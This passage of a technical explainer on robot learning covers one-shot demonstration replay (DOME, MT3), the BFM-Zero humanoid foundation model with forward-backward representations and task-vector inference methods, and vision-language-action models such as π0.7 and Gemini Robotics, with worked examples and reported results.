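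The near-perfect scores depended partly on the test, which kept objects within an area of about 20 by 15 cm. When Vitiello and colleagues ran DOME on their own ten tasks, over a larger area, it averaged 56%. Most failures came from finding the wrong outline of the object. DOME also failed every attempt to put a plate in a dish rack, because the wrist camera has to see the whole object at the start, which forced the demonstrator to begin too far away.

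*One-Shot Dual-Arm Imitation Learning* (Wang and Johns, 2025) extended the approach to two arms. The system first estimates the pose with a fixed camera, gradually combines this with estimates from a wrist camera, and uses the wrist camera alone for the final approach. The arms then replay a coordinated motion. In some tasks, one arm keeps an object still while the other works on it. In others, the robot first puts an object back where it was during the demonstration so it can repeat the original joint movements exactly.

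The robot attempted six two-armed tasks ten times under each of three conditions, and succeeded about 77% of the time overall. The best of three other methods reached 24%. With objects flat on a plain table, the robot's success rate was about 93%. Other objects, a changed background and partial obstruction of the view reduced it to about 83%, and tilting the target object as well reduced it to about 53%. In the tilted trials, the fixed camera often gave such a poor first estimate that the wrist camera captured too little of the object to correct it. Inserting a pencil into a sharpener was the hardest task, with two successes in ten with the target tilted. The pencil and other obstructions sometimes hid so much of the sharpener that the arm stopped moving.

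### A thousand tasks in 17 hours

Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025) reported the largest test of the method in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*. They spent 17 hours recording one demonstration of each of 1,000 tasks on a single robot arm. Their system, Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer (MT3), stores all the recordings and carries out an instruction in four steps.

1. It reads the name of the skill from the instruction, such as "open bottle", and finds every recording of that skill.
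2. It outlines the object in the camera image and selects the recording whose object is most similar in shape and pose.
3. It estimates how the pose differs from the one in the recording and moves the gripper to the matching starting pose.
4. It replays the recorded gripper velocities.

MT3 handles a new object the same way, treating an unfamiliar mug as if it were the most similar mug in the recordings.

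The tasks involved 402 objects. The same skill on a different object counts as a new task in the total of 1,000, so ten of the tasks are placing a plate on a coaster. There were 534 skills with distinct motions, which is probably a better measure of variety and still a large number. Each task was a single interaction, such as picking up a mug or placing a mug already in the gripper onto a coaster.

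The researchers ran each task twice, with the object in a random position and turned by up to 45°, under varied lighting and with 5 to 20 other objects in view. They did the same for 100 other tasks with objects that appeared in no recording. MT3 succeeded in 78.25% of the 2,000 trials on familiar objects and 68% of the 200 on new ones. The mix of tasks also differed, so the gap between these rates doesn't isolate the effect of a new object. Insertions, which are often difficult, made up 11% of the tasks with familiar objects and 7% of those with new ones.

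An expert then examined the failures on familiar objects.

| Cause | Share of failures | Where it tended to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recording selected | 22.3% | Partly hidden objects, or small parts that mattered |
| Object outlined wrongly | 19.5% | Transparent objects and cluttered scenes |
| Pose estimated wrongly | 23.9% | Large changes in pose that showed the camera a different side |
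| Tasks with an object in the gripper | 20.2% | Objects held differently from the demonstration |
| Other | about 9% | |

The published shares add up to only about 95%. Wiping, stirring, placing and grasping tolerate small errors, and each succeeded more than 80% of the time, while plugs and small keys required millimetre accuracy.

Small parts caused errors even in tasks that tolerate some imprecision, because the pose estimator relies mainly on an object's overall shape. It could miss a kettle's spout and turn the gripper 180° the wrong way. In *One-Shot Imitation Learning with Invariance Matching for Robotic Manipulation*, Zhang and Boularias (2024) instead train a network to pick out the parts that matter for an action, such as the handle for grasping a cup, and calculate the gripper's pose from those parts alone. On 22 new simulated tasks with one demonstration each, this method succeeded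 41.3% of the time, compared with 29.8% for the best earlier method. But the network first has to learn from demonstrations of 18 other tasks.

### Replay against behavioural cloning

Dreczkowski and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 3,450 trials to test whether replay makes better use of demonstrations than training a policy on them. They compared MT3 with a single cloned policy that handled the whole task, and with three systems that split the task into two phases but used cloning for one or both.

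Part of this experiment used 12 tasks with familiar objects and eight with new ones, and varied the number of demonstrations per task from one to 50. MT3 with three demonstrations per task outperformed every other system with 50, on both familiar and new objects. Splitting the task into two phases helped even when cloning handled both. With fewer than ten demonstrations per task, the systems that split the task needed about a tenth as much data as the single policy.

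Each success rate for familiar objects came from 36 trials, so an observed rate of 80% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 65% to 90%. Small differences between the systems are therefore unreliable. The cloned policies had plenty of training data for reaching the object, because the researchers simulated 1,000 approaches for every demonstration. The researchers did not test any large pre-trained robot models.

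The advantage of replay may not last with more data. The split systems improved quickly up to ten demonstrations per task and had levelled off by about 50, while the single policy improved faster between ten and 50. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect the single policy to overtake the split systems eventually, but it did not do so in the experiment.

The other part kept the total at 150 demonstrations and spread them over 10, 30 or 50 tasks. The single policy improved as the tasks became more varied, even though it had fewer demonstrations of each. With 50 tasks, it did about as well as it had with 600 demonstrations of 12 tasks. With more tasks, MT3 did better on new objects, since it was more likely to have a recording of something similar. But it did worse on familiar ones, because it sometimes selected a recording of a different object in a more similar pose. Adding a task to MT3 requires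 no retraining, but a new recording can change what the robot does on an old task that uses the same skill.

### What an operator can check in advance

Once MT3 has selected a recording and estimated the pose, the gripper's intended motion relative to the object is fixed. An operator can watch the recording, overlay the object's old and new shapes on a screen to check whether they match, and cancel the run if they don't. An operator can't check a cloned policy this way, because its next action depends on camera images captured during the run.

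About two thirds of the failures in the thousand-task experiment came from errors in selecting the recording, outlining the object or estimating the pose, all of which happen before the arm moves. If an operator had caught every one of these errors, about 91% of the remaining runs would have succeeded, compared with 78% without checks. That figure is an upper limit, because an operator would easily see on the screen that a kettle was facing the wrong way, but would probably not notice an error of a few millimetres, which is enough for a plug to miss its socket. Dreczkowski and colleagues did not test how many errors people notice.

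MT3 replays the recorded motion without looking for obstacles, so if someone has put a glass next to the mug since the demonstration, the arm may knock it over. The experiments included many other objects, but none blocked the recorded motion. Because the gripper's path is set before the run, a program could check whether it passes through the glass. This would be much harder with a policy that chooses its movements as it goes.

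### Tasks that need more than a replay

Once the replay starts, MT3 cannot detect errors or adjust its motion. This matters most for soft objects, which respond differently each time. Folding fabric requires adjustments as the cloth moves. Putting a book in a backpack often failed because the robot had to lift the flap with the book, and flaps that looked alike behaved differently. Pushing an object in several steps requires feedback for the same reason.

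Other tasks need a motion that nobody has recorded. Pouring from a kettle into a different container may require a slightly different path, and swiping a card on another cash register depends on where its slot is. If the right motion lies between two recordings, MT3 selects one and cannot blend them. A cloned policy could in principle learn the motion in between, given enough examples.

The method also assumes that only one object's position matters. Suppose the demonstrator pushes a mug up against a bowl, and the two later start further apart. If the robot shifts the whole recorded motion to match the mug's new position, the mug will stop short of the bowl. Vitiello and colleagues point out that one demonstration is not enough to determine what the robot should do in such cases, so the demonstrator would have to give several.

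For longer tasks, a person or a planner must choose the sequence of recordings. Dreczkowski and colleagues prompted the language model Grok 3 to plan tasks from a list of MT3's skills, but did not run the plans on the robot. For toast on a plate, it produced three sensible steps. For a cocktail, its plan included pouring from a measuring cup without first putting down the bottle or picking up the cup. An operator could still inspect each recorded motion in that plan, but would also have to notice that the sequence made no sense. When the task was to make breakfast, the model returned "none", with the explanation that the request was too vague.

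## BFM-Zero, a humanoid that takes rewards, poses or motions as instructions

A humanoid cannot just replay a recorded motion, because it has to keep its balance. Steps that worked in the recording may tip it over after a push or on a slippery floor, so it needs a policy that reacts at every moment. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained such a policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The policy had no particular task during training. Afterwards, a person can request a behaviour with a reward formula, a body pose or a recorded motion. A program converts any of these into a list of 256 numbers, the task vector z, which the policy takes as input alongside the robot's sensor readings. Researchers call such a policy a behavioural foundation model, because one round of training supports many later tasks.

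### Splitting the future into two factors

Touati and Ollivier (2021) point out in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* that an agent with hand-picked successor features would need a separate feature for every goal state to be able to reach any goal. Their forward-backward representation instead learns its features from how the environment behaves.

It starts from the successor measure M(s, a, s′). This is Dayan's successor representation, the expected discounted visits to each state s′, with the first action a as an extra input. An action value is the sum of these visits, each multiplied by the reward at the visited state:

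Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) · r(s′)

No table of M could cover all of a humanoid's states, so the method approximates it with two short vectors:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

The forward vector F depends on where the robot is, what it does next and which policy it then follows. The backward vector B depends only on the state the robot might reach, and ρ(s′) is the share of the training data that this state makes up. Substituting this into the action value gives

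Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · Σ ρ(s′) B(s′) r(s′)

The sum is the average of reward times B over the training data. The method uses this average as the task vector z, so the action value becomes F(s, a, z) · z. By definition, the policy for z always takes the action with the highest value. Because these are the policy's own action values, it meets the Bellman condition for an optimal policy. If the factorisation is exact, the robot behaves optimally for any reward, including rewards nobody had thought of during training.

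F is a set of successor features, and the features they add up are the entries of B after a fixed rescaling. One network covers a continuous range of policies, one for each z, so there is no library of stored policies.

Training requires no rewards from the operator because M, like successor features, satisfies its own Bellman equation, in which a visit to s′ counts as a reward of 1. The program draws recorded steps, random destinations and random task vectors, and adjusts F and B to fit this equation. It can learn from every recorded step, because each one is a visit to some state.

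Touati and Ollivier tested the method in mazes, on the video game Ms. Pac-Man and on a simulated Fetch arm that had to reach points in space. The method compared well with goal-conditioned methods, including hindsight relabelling. The agents' long-range behaviour was good, but the method blurred differences in reward between nearby states.

Some blurring is unavoidable. Touati and Ollivier prove that an exact factorisation exists in a finite environment if the vectors are long enough. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that the vectors need at least as many entries as there are state-action pairs. A robot whose joints can take any angle has infinitely many such pairs, so no finite vector is long enough. With shorter vectors, the predicted action values are always arbitrarily wrong for some rewards.

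The 2021 paper shows that if F · B is wrong by ε on average, the policy loses at most 3ε / (1 − γ) times the largest reward. BFM-Zero uses γ = 0.98, which makes this bound 150ε for rewards between 0 and 1. The best possible total is 50, so the bound is uninformative once ε exceeds a third. F · B averages 50, so even a 1% error, or ε = 0.5, is above that limit.

Zheng and colleagues also point out that F and the policy depend on each other during training, so the usual proof that learning converges doesn't apply. Their simpler variant learns F for the fixed policy that collected the data, then chooses the action that would be best if the robot followed that policy afterwards. This variant loses the guarantee of optimal behaviour, but it improved performance on new tasks by 24% on average across 10 simulated domains.

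### A reward as a task vector

Suppose the training data contain four states in equal numbers, and the vectors have two entries. An operator who wants the robot to stand gives a reward of 1 to each of the two standing states.

| State | B(s) | Reward for standing | Reward × B(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, arms down | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Standing, arms raised | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Sitting | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
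| Lying | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Average | | | (0.5, 0) |

The task vector is (0.5, 0). The robot is lying on the floor and can either start getting up or wait for one step first. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the discounted steps add up to 10. If getting up takes two steps, the robot spends 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 discounted steps on the floor and 8.1 standing. Standing and floor states each make up half of the data, so F is twice these numbers, with standing first: (16.2, 3.8). The value of getting up is 16.2 × 0.5 + 3.8 × 0 = 8.1. If the robot waits first, F is (14.58, 5.42) and the value is 7.29, so it gets up immediately.

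Suppose the operator wants the arms raised and rewards only the second state. The average is (0.25, 0), which points in the same direction as before, so the robot will get up again. But this average doesn't favour raising the arms, because B is the same for both standing states. If the operator gives +1 for raised arms and −1 for lowered ones, the average is (0, 0), which doesn't favour any behaviour over another.

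This is an extreme case of the method treating any reward uncorrelated with B as zero, a limitation that Touati and Ollivier acknowledge. Longer vectors preserve more distinctions, and about 100 entries were enough for their navigation tasks. But as with any learned features, an operator cannot look up which distinctions are missing.

An operator can also tell the agent what to avoid, by subtracting the backward vectors of forbidden states:

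z = B(target) − λ · Σ B(forbidden)

The operator has to choose λ, and the result is a preference that the rest of the task can outweigh, not an explicit limit. BFM-Zero's B also describes only the robot's own body, such as its pose, its height and its speed relative to the direction it faces, so no task vector can refer to a doorway or a glass on the floor.

### Poses and motions

Poses and motions need no reward formula.

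| Instruction | Task vector in BFM-Zero |
|---|---|
| Reward | Average of reward × B(s) over 400,000 recorded states |
| Pose | B(pose) |
| Motion | At each step, the sum of B over the next few frames |

The formula for a pose follows from the one for a reward. If only one state has a reward, the average is that state's backward vector, up to a scale that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. For a motion, the vector keeps changing to represent where the body should be in the next few moments. On the physical robot, Li and colleagues looked three frames ahead.

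Because all three kinds of instruction produce the same kind of vector, an operator can combine them. Adding the rewards for walking backwards and raising the arms made the robot do both. A vector halfway between the vectors for two movements produced a plausible intermediate movement without further training.

### Training the humanoid

BFM-Zero builds on Meta Motivo, a behavioural foundation model for a simulated human figure. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) introduced Meta Motivo in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, combining forward-backward learning with a term that keeps the figure's movements close to recordings of people. The model could follow motions, reach poses and maximise rewards. But it did poorly on tasks far from the recordings, particularly movements on the ground, and its falling and standing could look unnatural.

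Li and colleagues trained BFM-Zero on 1,024 simulated G1 robots at once, for about 192 million steps. At the robot's 50 actions per second, this is about 44 days of movement. They also used 40 recordings of human motion, about 2.4 hours in total, adapted to the robot's body. The recordings show how the body moves but not which motor commands would produce the movement, so the robot couldn't learn from them by behavioural cloning.

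A policy trained in a simulation with fixed physics may fail on a real robot whose physics differ slightly. The researchers randomised the friction, the centre of mass and the joint offsets, varied the mass of each body part by up to 5%, added sensor noise and pushed the robot at random. About 30% of episodes began with the robot falling. The policy received only what the real robot can sense, namely its joint angles and speeds, its rotation and the direction of gravity, plus a short history of these readings and its own actions. F and B also received information that only a simulator can supply, such as the exact height and speed of every body part. This is possible because, as in DDPG, the policy is a separate network that picks the actions, and only the policy runs on the robot.

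The action network learns to maximise the average of

F(s, a, z) · z + 0.05 × H(s, a, z) + 0.02 × P(s, a, z)

The first term is the value of the task. H measures how human the movement will look. It is calculated using another network, which learns to distinguish the recordings from the robot's movements. The robot gets a higher reward for movements that this network misclassifies as recordings. P is the expected total of six penalties, which the robot receives for approaching a joint's limit, changing commands abruptly, touching its own body, tilting its feet, rolling its ankles and slipping.

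The operator's instruction sets only the task in the first term. The vector z also enters the other two terms, partly so that a vector for dancing leads to movements resembling the recorded dances. But an operator cannot change the recordings, the list of penalties or the weights of 0.05 and 0.02, because the action network has already learned to balance all three terms. The robot therefore tends to protect its joints even if a reward formula doesn't mention them, but an operator who would accept an odd-looking movement if it were steadier can't request one.

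The penalties were essential on the real robot. Without them, scores in simulation were about the same and sometimes better, but the real robot became highly unstable because it placed its feet less precisely and used large motor commands that the simulator modelled poorly. Li and colleagues conclude that simulated scores cannot always predict performance on the real robot.

### Scores in simulation

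Li and colleagues compared the deployable policy with an idealised one that received all the simulator's information and was trained and tested without randomised physics. They also ran the deployable policy in a second simulator, MuJoCo. The reward score is the total reward per task, averaged over 24 tasks that each last 500 steps and give at most 1 point per step. The errors are distances between the intended and actual joint angles, in radians, combined over all 29 joints.

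| Policy and test | Reward score | Motion error | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged information, fixed physics | 299.3 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Deployable, randomised physics | 221.9 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Deployable, second simulator | 207.3 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Deployable, second simulator, unfamiliar motions and poses | not applicable | 1.03 | 1.47 |

The deployable policy was about 26% worse than the idealised policy at rewards, earning about 44% of the maximum compared with 60%. It was only 2% worse at motions and 11% worse at poses. Moving to the second simulator made little difference, which suggests that the randomised physics worked as intended.

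The reward score is lower partly because many of the rewards are sparse, so a robot that does nearly the right thing may get no reward. Li and colleagues suspect that the conversion from reward to task vector also lowers the score. It uses a random sample of recorded states, so the same reward formula gives a slightly different vector each time. The scores were fairly consistent for walking forward slowly, but a few of the vectors for standing still performed very badly.

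This makes a reward formula an unreliable instruction unless the operator checks the resulting vector. Once a vector has worked well, the operator can save it and skip the conversion next time.

The 2.4 hours of recordings don't show everything the policy can do either. Li and colleagues ran the policy with 1,000 random vectors and compared each resulting movement with the most similar recording. The typical distance was about 1.5 on their measure, whereas the trained policy follows a recording to within about 0.6. Many of the movements were therefore clearly different from anything in the recordings.

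### On the physical robot

A single policy handled all the zero-shot tests on the physical robot. It followed walks, dances and sports movements, including some extracted from ordinary videos. It moved smoothly through a random sequence of poses and came close even to physically impossible ones. In response to rewards, it sat, crouched, walked at a requested speed and raised its arms. One arm-raising reward produced several postures, depending on which recorded states the program had sampled.

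Most of this evidence consists of demonstrations rather than success rates. For six motions, the researchers measured an average error of 1.14 on the robot and 0.80 in a randomised simulation. If the error were spread evenly over the joints, that would be about 12° per joint on the robot and 9° in simulation. They describe the difference as only 0.0117 radians (0.7°) per joint, but they seem to have divided the total difference by 29, the number of joints. This understates the gap, because the combined error grows with the square root of the number of joints. Some of the gap may come from the robot's random starting poses.

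The robot also recovered well from disturbances. When someone shoved it while it was holding a T-pose, it pulled in its arms, took several quick steps, slowed down and spread its arms again. After someone dragged it to the ground, it stood up and resumed the pose. The instruction throughout was the vector for a motionless T-pose, so someone who knew only the instruction would not have expected the robot to start running.

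If the vector from the formula doesn't work well, a program can search for a better one. The researchers attached a 4 kg payload to the robot's torso and had it stand on one leg. With the original vector, it lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. They then tried many variations of the vector in simulation, kept the best, and generated new variations around those. The resulting vector kept the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. After a change in friction, a similar search over a sequence of vectors reduced the error on a leaping motion by about 29%. Neither search changed the network's weights, so the policy could already balance with the payload, but the pose formula hadn't produced the right vector.

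### A well-fitted reward can produce the wrong behaviour

For a forward-backward model, the average of reward times B(s) gives the same vector as a least-squares fit, which finds the weighted sum of features with the smallest average squared difference from the requested reward. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that this can fail because the fit treats all recorded states equally, but the robot's behaviour depends mostly on which states have the highest rewards.

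Suppose a model has one feature, pelvis height, plus a constant. An operator wants the robot to sit and would accept standing as a second choice, but not crouching. The data contain 100 states.

| State | Height | Number of records | Requested reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting | 0 | 2 | 1 | −0.08 |
| Crouching | 1 | 49 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Standing | 2 | 49 | 0.3 | 0.26 |

The fit is within 0.1 of the requested reward for 98 of the 100 states. But it gives the highest reward to standing, so the robot stands when the operator wanted it to sit. Even a poor fit to the requested rewards would have made the robot sit, as long as its reward decreased with height.

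Tu and colleagues express this as a bound on the value the robot loses:

loss ≤ ‖ΔM‖ × ‖Δr‖

Here Δr is the largest error in the fitted reward, and ΔM is the difference between where the robot spends its time and where an optimal robot would. If either is zero, no performance is lost. Least squares is meant to reduce only the error in the reward.

Nobody knows in advance where an optimal robot would spend its time, so the proposed remedy, BLS, relies on a rule of thumb that good policies spend more time in high-reward states. It divides the recorded states into a high-reward group and the rest. Starting from the least-squares vector, it raises the lowest fitted rewards in the high-reward group and lowers the highest ones in the other group. A penalty term discourages fitted rewards from moving too far from the original fit. This takes less than 1.4 seconds on one graphics card, and the robot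 doesn't need to try anything out.

The researchers tested BLS in simulation on nine sets of navigation and manipulation tasks. It raised the average success rate from 40.8% to 44.8% with a forward-backward model, and from 28.7% to 35.1% when averaged over five kinds of model. Two earlier methods that let the robot practise each task for 20 episodes reached 20.8% and 27.7%.

The gains were larger on a simulated humanoid. BLS raised the average score of five published models trained with Meta Motivo's method from 0.496 to 0.648 over 45 tasks, on a scale that compares each score with an expert's. A different starting formula, which gives extra weight to high-reward states, scored 0.613 on its own, and BLS raised this to 0.700.

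The same researchers gave the humanoid 50 target poses. When they rewarded closeness to each pose and used least squares to turn that reward into a vector, the humanoid succeeded 14.4% of the time, compared with 50.0% when they used B(pose) directly. Both methods used the same policy and had the same goals, so an operator who wants a pose is better off supplying the pose than a reward. Refining the pose vector with BLS gave 51.6%, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

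Longer vectors do not necessarily help, even though they can represent more rewards. In one maze, increasing the length from 50 to 500 entries reduced the success rate with least squares from 74.3% to 9.2%, while BLS stayed close to 80% or above. Li and colleagues had noticed something similar with BFM-Zero. Its reward score rose as they lengthened the vectors to 512 entries, then fell from 307 to 252 at 1,024, although it continued to get better at following motions. When they searched for better vectors on some of the tasks where the largest model had done badly, that model matched or outperformed the smaller ones, so it had learned the behaviours but the reward formula had not produced good vectors for them.

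The choice of recorded states also matters. In further tests by Li and colleagues, states sampled from the human recordings gave better vectors for ordinary walking, while states from the robot's own experience gave better ones for unusual tasks such as crouching or turning on the spot. The best choice for a new task may not be obvious to an operator.

BLS also has settings that depend on the task. Tasks with sparse rewards work better when the vector can move far from the least-squares fit, while those with more gradual rewards need it to stay close. BLS reduced the success rate on some tasks, for example from 51.5% to 45.7% in one maze. Its rule of thumb has no proof, and Tu and colleagues did not test BLS on a physical robot.

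### Demonstrations that no longer match the physics

A program can also infer the task vector z from a demonstration that includes the demonstrator's actions, by searching for the z whose policy would have taken the most similar actions in the recorded states. But if the robot has since become heavier or its joints have worn, the same actions will take it to different states, where the policy may not do what the demonstrator would have done.

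In *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026) tested how much this matters in simulation, using a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a fast runner called the cheetah. They trained the models and inferred each task vector from four demonstrations, all under normal physics. They then changed one physical property at a time, for example increasing the walker's mass by up to 100%, tilting gravity by up to 37° for the four-legged robot, or reducing the cheetah's motor strength by up to 30%. Performance with ordinary inference fell steeply as the changes grew. The cheetah earned almost no reward when its joints had moderate extra friction.

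The remedy keeps the trained model unchanged and alters only how the program chooses z. Ordinary inference minimises the average error over the demonstrated states. Robust inference minimises the error that would result if the robot spent more time in the states where the policy imitates worst. A parameter ε sets how much of the robot's time can shift to those states.

Suppose there are 10 demonstrated states and two candidate vectors. The first has no error in nine states and an error of 1 in the tenth, for an average of 0.1. The second has an error of 0.2 in every state. Ordinary inference selects the first. If ε is 0.2, a fifth of the robot's time can move from those nine states to the tenth. The first vector's average error can then rise to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, while the second's stays at 0.2, so robust inference selects the second.

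The experiments used an ε of 0.8, which can correspond to a small change in the physics. According to a bound in the paper, with γ = 0.98, changing the next-state probabilities by 1.6% at each step could shift up to 80% of the robot's discounted time.

This simple version, RBFM-Light, may prepare the robot for shifts that no physics could produce. Another version, RBFM-Heavy, considers only patterns of visits that the demonstrator's policy could generate under some possible physics. RBFM-Heavy generally did best, followed by RBFM-Light, and their advantage over ordinary inference grew with the size of the change. Choosing a vector took 10 minutes with RBFM-Heavy, 5 with RBFM-Light and 1 with ordinary inference. Two earlier methods that train a robust policy for each task separately took more than five hours and did worse in the experiment that compared them.

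Larger values of ε increased robustness but slightly reduced performance under normal physics. The benefit also depended on how much data was used in the original training. With 100,000 recorded steps, no method was consistently better, and a clear advantage appeared only with a million. Because the demonstrations came from a behavioural foundation model, some task vector could probably reproduce them closely, which may not be true of demonstrations by a person. When Agrawal and colleagues restricted the four-legged robot's motor commands too severely, no choice of z could compensate, and the robot could no longer do the tasks with any of the methods.

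## Large robot models told what to do in words

BFM-Zero's task vectors describe only the robot's own body, so an operator cannot use one to ask for a mug. Instructions in words, such as "put the mug on the top shelf", can refer to anything in view of the robot's cameras. To follow them, the robot needs a policy that links words to objects and objects to movements, but robot recordings cover only a small share of the objects and phrases people use. Engineers therefore start with a vision-language model, a network already trained to interpret images and text from the web, and train it further to output robot actions. The resulting model is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

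*RoboColosseum* (2026) describes several large robot models that take instructions in words. OpenVLA, from 2024, predicts actions from camera images and an instruction, and engineers can train it further on demonstrations from the place where the robot will work. π0.5, from 2025, was trained on data from several kinds of robot and from the web, so that it could handle objects in homes it had never been in.

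### From a sentence to a movement

π0.5 comes from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, whose newest listed model in October 2026 was π0.7. According to Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, it has about 5 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a network. About 4 billion belong to Gemma 3, a vision-language model. This part receives the text, the robot's joint angles and images from up to four cameras, including frames from the last few seconds.

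A smaller network, the action expert, takes Gemma's internal activity as input and outputs the next 50 movements, another use of action chunking. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds at 50 commands per second, before it switches to a newer prediction. The action expert uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion, to turn random numbers into a movement in five steps. Like a diffusion policy, it can produce one of several recorded ways to grasp a mug instead of averaging them.

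The training is behavioural cloning with a longer list of inputs. It adjusts the network to

maximise E[ log π(a | o, C) ]

where a is the recorded run of movements, o is what the robot had recently observed, and C is the prompt, meaning everything the engineers tell the model about the task. E averages over all the recordings. In other words, the recorded movement should be as probable as possible given the images and the prompt. The formula contains no reward, so the model learns what an instruction means only from the movements that accompanied similar words, plus whatever Gemma had already learned about those words.

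### Describing a recording afterwards

When a robot takes instructions in words, hindsight relabelling replaces the original instruction with a sentence describing what the robot did. If someone asked for the mug to go on the shelf and the arm put it in the sink, the recording is a poor example of the original instruction but a good example of "put the mug in the sink". A formula can relabel a position, but a person or another model has to write the sentence, and a wrong description teaches the robot a wrong meaning.

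Ai and colleagues collected recordings of many tasks and then divided them into segments with detailed descriptions. A recording labelled "clean the kitchen" might contain a segment labelled "open the fridge door". They also described how well each attempt went, using three labels:

- the length of the attempt, rounded to the nearest 500 steps;
- a quality score from 1 to 5;
- whether the robot made a mistake during the segment.

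An attempt that took 1,900 steps gets the label 2,000, which is 40 seconds at 50 steps per second. With these labels, a slow and clumsy attempt is a correct example of doing the task slowly and clumsily. The researchers could therefore train on failures and on runs by earlier versions of the model, data that engineers often throw away. When they use the robot, they ask for quality 5, no mistakes, and a length that only 15% of that task's recordings beat.

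A quarter of the training examples are also relabelled with subgoal images, which show how the scene should look shortly afterwards. Many of these are real frames from later in the same recording, usually no more than four seconds ahead, much like the goals in the "future" strategy of hindsight experience replay. When the robot is working, no later frame exists, so a separate image model generates the subgoal image from the current view and the instruction.

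To test whether the quality and speed labels were useful, Ai and colleagues ranked their recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts by speed and quality. They made four datasets, containing the best 30%, 50%, 80% and all of the recordings, and trained one model with labels and one without on each. The models with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average recording got worse. Without labels, adding the worse recordings could make the model worse.

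An operator can also strengthen the effect of the labels. At each of the five steps that produce a movement, the network computes one correction with the labels in the prompt and another without them, then applies

correction = with + β × (with − without)

If the network would shift a planned position by 2 mm with the labels and 1 mm without them, a β of 1.7 makes the shift 2 + 1.7 × (2 − 1) = 3.7 mm. Ai and colleagues used β values between 1.3 and 2.2 on tasks that needed dexterity.

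The survivorship bias from the mug-toss example may also occur here. If annotators mark the few tosses that land on the shelf as free of mistakes, a model asked for an attempt without mistakes would imitate only those and might toss the next mug. The failed tosses are also in the data, but they are labelled as mistakes, which the operator never asks for. Annotators could prevent this by giving lucky tosses a low quality score, but they would have to judge the method as well as the result.

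### New homes and new tasks

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that did not appear in its training data. They wrote 14 scenarios, each with three to six consecutive instructions, such as tidying items away or wiping up a spill. π0.7 followed clearly more instructions than π0.5 and π0.6. Across their experiments, success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar ones, including familiar tasks on a robot that had never done them.

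It is hard to be sure that a task is new to a robot when the training data are this large. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), researchers asked a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task they had never recorded. After a long search of the training data, they found two recordings of a robot handling an air fryer's basket and some related data from a public dataset. The model had therefore been trained on air fryers, though in scenes that looked quite different.

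The robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task when told only to load the sweet potato. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues say a single instruction would not be enough for unfamiliar tasks this long, which can take up to five minutes. This agrees with Skild AI's poor results on such tasks when the instruction was only in words.

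The researchers then used the coach's sentences to train a second model, called the high-level policy, to choose the next instruction based on the camera images, the overall task and the instructions so far. On five unfamiliar tasks, the robot performed about as well with this policy as with a live coach, and nobody had to record any new arm movements. An overseer can read the robot's next step because it is written as a sentence, but the sentence doesn't show how the arm will carry out the step or whether it will follow the instruction.

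As in the drawing experiments by Patel and colleagues, variety in the training data mattered more than quantity. Ai and colleagues trained one version without the 20% of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first version did much worse on short, unfamiliar tasks.

### New bodies

The hardest test of transfer between robot bodies was folding a shirt with two UR5e industrial arms. All the folding data came from smaller, lighter robots. The training data included UR5e arms doing other tasks, so only the combination of body and task was new.

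Ten operators with an average of 375 hours of practice controlling robots remotely provided the comparison. They had folded shirts with the smaller robot but never with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without a warm-up.

| | Success rate | Average progress through the task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 80% | 85.6% |
| Human operators, first attempts | 80.6% | 90.9% |

The operators made only 30 attempts, so their true success rate could be from about 63% to 90%. They would probably also have improved with practice. The result is still impressive, because copying the smaller robot's movements would not have been enough. People operating that robot usually tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 grasped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms better. In another task, putting a shirt in a bag, the smaller robot had used one arm to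 hold the bag open. A single UR5e arm, which can reach higher, lifted the shirt in.

This flexibility makes the robot harder to predict. An operator who had watched every folding video in the training data would have known the UR5e's task but expected the wrong grasp. But with replay methods such as MT3, the operator can watch the motion in advance.

Google DeepMind's robot models have developed in a similar direction since *Gemini Robotics* (2025). *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a vision-language-action (VLA) model that controls an entire humanoid, where earlier versions controlled only the upper body. When told to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf, the humanoid Apollo 2 walks to the table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and puts it in the bin. The same model can tie knots with a five-fingered hand and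 pack objects tightly with two-fingered grippers.

For long tasks, a separate model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 does the planning. It breaks the task into steps and leaves the movements to whichever VLA the robot uses (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). It also tracks progress so the robot can retry a step that fails.

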